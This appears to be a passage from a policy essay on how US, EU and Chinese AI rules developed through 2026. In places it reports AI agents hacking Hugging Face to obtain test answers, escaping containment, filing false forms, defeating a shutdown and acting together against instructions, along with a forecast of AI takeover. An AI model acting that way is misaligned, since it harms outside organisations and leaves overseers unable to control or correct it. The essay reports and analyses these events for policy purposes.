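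The government could answer that rivals can copy a model's abilities by training on its replies, which Anthropic itself has often warned about. The essay points out that the same rules exempt compiled software, although engineers can reconstruct the original code from it with a lot of work. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and the department lifted the controls a week later.

Critics of the order disagreed about what was wrong with it. The R Street Institute objected to the use of export controls, arguing that they work only where there are physical goods to track. Anthropic objected to the process and repeated that the government should have a statutory power to block unsafe models. The FRONTIER Act would at least have required the Commerce Secretary to show adequate evidence at a hearing.

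### OpenAI's restricted launch

Two White House offices then asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before release. On 26 June OpenAI opened the model to about 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary but said it did not want to release models this way in future.

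The restriction ended on about 8 July, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). A White House official denied giving OpenAI clearance, saying the company didn't need any. The general release was due the next day, after technical testing and talks with the company (Holmberg, 2026, in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*).

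GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the series that officials had just finished reviewing, was one of the models behind the attack that Hugging Face announced a week later. The review covered what the public might do with GPT-5.6, but the attack happened during an internal test. Even a perfect review before release would have missed that danger unless it also covered how the developer tested the model.

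### Companies and lawmakers change their minds

On 25 June, before the attack, Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act in the House. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) says developers would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents. The department would have 48 hours to pass the most serious reports to congressional leaders. Because the bill covers capabilities, a company could have to report a danger before it harmed anyone, which the state laws mostly don't require. But the department would set the thresholds after consulting developers, so the bill's effect would depend largely on how strict the department was.

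On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter contains no new measurements, but many of the signatories had access to evidence that legislators did not, and they were asking for limits on their own industry.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53. In August it became the first major AI laboratory to ask California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). It wanted the law to cover models still in training or testing, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. By then Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar escapes, and none of the cases had triggered the law.

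OpenAI did change its mind, but it proposed a narrow definition of an incident, which covered conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The attack on Hugging Face clearly fits, but a law written around that attack would have missed the next three incidents to come to light. In the visa applications and the false homicide tip, the models only filled in forms, and in OpenAI's own escape in September, a model only consulted an outside chatbot.

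Pho reports that Senator Wiener thinks Newsom should have signed the original bill, SB 1047. The strongest argument for his view is the bill's shutdown requirement, which Lofgren had criticised as a "kill switch". OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed in September, and SB 1047 would have given California a legal reason to ask beforehand whether it worked. The bill would also have introduced outside audits.

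The same events exposed weaknesses in SB 1047. Its coverage depended on training cost and computing power, and Anthropic has since shown that very capable models can fall below such a threshold. Nobody can know whether a law would have made a company test its shutdown system more carefully. Wiener's argument about time is stronger. He introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and SB 53, its weaker successor, took effect almost 23 months later, in January 2026. That is close to Transformer's guess that a law might take 24 months.

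On 12 September Amodei published an essay asking the industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI publicly agreed the same day, according to Parekh. Amodei's reasons were that AI had begun to help build its successors across the industry, and that OpenAI's agents had shown that a large group of them could act together against people's instructions. He forecast that within six to twelve months such a group could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers, and might do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

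Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, had already rejected calls for a slowdown. Parekh agrees with Huang but notes that Amodei's forecast is specific enough to check by September 2027. This makes it more useful to a government than most warnings, though Amodei's company might benefit from the rules it wants.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The US government's main response to the summer's incidents was a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside evaluator, and put an independent board committee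 in charge of the results.

These are sensible controls, and the accord expressly says that models should not hack other people's systems. But the reports go to the company's own board. Mascellino doesn't mention them going to the government or the public, so an outsider couldn't tell whether a signatory had kept its word. The accord creates no new regulatory requirement, and Trump called it "morally binding".

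The signatories disagreed with the White House about what the document meant. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. The document mentions possible future laws.

Basu also notes that on the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The reported conduct is closer to the history of asbestos and tobacco than anything earlier in the public record on AI, though ignoring a warning is not the same as misleading legislators. It is awkward for evidence-first policy that the warnings reached the public through a newspaper rather than a disclosure law.

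On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. The American Bazaar's *Trump creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to coordinate US AI strategy* (2026) names Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as the force's leader. The co-leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and the White House chief of staff.

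The group is supposed to consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, and to keep America ahead. Trump opposes slowing AI development, saying a slowdown would help China. None of the named leaders comes from CAISI, the government's testing office. But Ferguson's agency can demand documents, and within two weeks it had confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. Those subpoenas have probably given the government more new information about the two companies than the accord has.

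### The EU and China

European legislators, by contrast, agreed the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models by early 2024, when there was much less evidence of dangerous abilities. The duties began to apply in August 2025. The AI Act was the earliest of the laws, and supporters of the evidence-first approach might have called it premature, but it was the one that covered the attack on Hugging Face.

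It captured only a notification. Europe had chosen its rules early, but the European Commission's power to enforce them began only on 2 August 2026, about two weeks after the attack became public.

China has also moved towards stricter rules. Its economic planning agency said on 3 November 2026 that it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*. That month, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human control and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival.

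These statements weaken but don't refute the argument that American restraint would be pointless because China doesn't care about the danger. An article in a party journal doesn't commit the government to anything, and a government can write safety standards while urging its companies to go faster. Evidence that China was willing to slow down would have to include something other countries could verify, such as limits on the computing power its laboratories use.

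### A fast response to weak encryption

The response to AI's discoveries in cryptography was much faster. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* says they told the US government first. They withheld the methods and the names of the algorithms. They saw no immediate threat to the public, and the newer US standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected.

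On 2 December, before the announcement, the National Security Agency told the operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the newer standards. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*. The public doesn't know when the companies first briefed officials, so it's unclear exactly how long the government took to act.

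Several conditions made this possible. Specialists can check a mathematical weakness for themselves, so officials didn't have to trust the companies or argue about probabilities. The remedy already existed, because NIST had published its first standards of this kind in 2024, after an eight-year competition. The NSA had authority over the networks it was addressing and had been planning the change for years. Moving faster also placed little burden on the AI companies and required no limits on any model.

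Evidence of a loss of control lacks nearly all of these. Investigators can dispute what an agent's behaviour means, there is no tested remedy, and stopping a training run costs a company money, so it may object. But governments can copy the preparation. Based on a mathematical argument from the 1990s, they funded new encryption standards long before anyone had built a quantum computer able to break the old ones. This precaution was expensive, and it turned out to protect against a different danger.

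A quick warning also has limits. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the first to know about the weaknesses, yet they do not expect to finish their own switch until the first half of 2027. Banks, hospitals and small firms will probably take longer. Other laboratories' models may find the same methods in the meantime. The NSA's advice does not address the models that first found them.

### Did evidence lead to rules?

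A supporter of evidence-first policy can read this record as a success. In September 2024 no American state had a law on catastrophic risk from frontier models. Less than two years later, three states had one and the EU's duties were in force. Newsom proposed mandatory safety standards after vetoing SB 1047, and OpenAI, which had fought SB 53, was asking for more of it. The main exception, the June order against Anthropic, is an example of what happens when a government imposes a limit without showing its evidence. The order took a widely used model from its customers, rested on a doubtful reading of the law and ended without a public finding.

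Singer, Ziosi and colleagues make this case for SB 53 in their November report. Dawn Song, one of the seventeen scholars of 2024, advised on the report. They write that risks once thought hypothetical are now "serious, documented concerns", and expect incidents to become more frequent and more serious. They call the law a first step and say more should follow. They think California still needs better outside testing, fuller reports on serious incidents, and an answer to AI that automates its own development. The call for fuller reports is a substantial concession to the critics, since reporting incidents was one of the law's main purposes.

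The most important evidence came from a victim, a newspaper and the companies themselves, and none of it came from the reporting laws. Supporters can fairly reply that SB 53 had been in force for only seven months when the attack became public, and that companies may have been more candid because they expected tougher laws. But companies might be less candid when the news is worse, and a policy that relies on their candour could then lose its evidence.

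The binding rules are also weaker than the evidence warrants. After two years, an American developer that finds a catastrophic danger in its own laboratory must document it and, in some circumstances, tell a state office, but it doesn't have to stop. The one federal order that stopped a model lasted 18 days and left no procedure in place.

Luck probably also kept the harm small. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to get answers to a test, so they had little reason to destroy anything. OpenAI had not designed that limit, and the same agents might have done much more damage with a different task. Containment had failed and Hugging Face had to find the intruders itself, so the modest losses are not evidence that institutions coped. If Amodei's forecast is right, the dangerous period runs from about March to September 2027. A law that legislators started drafting when he published the forecast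 would arrive in about August 2028 if it took as long as California's.

The AI Futures Project thinks that waiting is already too slow. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, every author expected AI able to replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. Lifland estimates that the companies' own measures would help little. Anthropic has promised to try waiting 14 days before using a new model in its research. If it kept this up throughout, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later. Postponing one large pretraining run by six weeks would delay it by two or three days.

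Lifland's group thinks that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead over China. It therefore wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, the group would have the United States restart development, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead.

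This argument depends heavily on a forecast that has changed a lot. Months earlier, even the author in the group who expected such AI soonest gave it no more than a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. A legislature could reasonably hesitate to stop an industry because of a date that changes so quickly. But the forecast moved earlier, partly because of evidence that AI was already speeding up one laboratory's research, which is the kind of evidence the scholars asked governments to watch for.

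Singer, Ziosi and colleagues agree with Lifland's group that AI building its own successors is the next problem, but they do not say when a rule must be ready. California's proposed cap on the computing power that laboratories devote to self-improving AI would be such a rule. Bills the legislature passes in 2027 normally take effect on 1 January 2028, after the year in which the AI Futures Project expects AI research to be automated.
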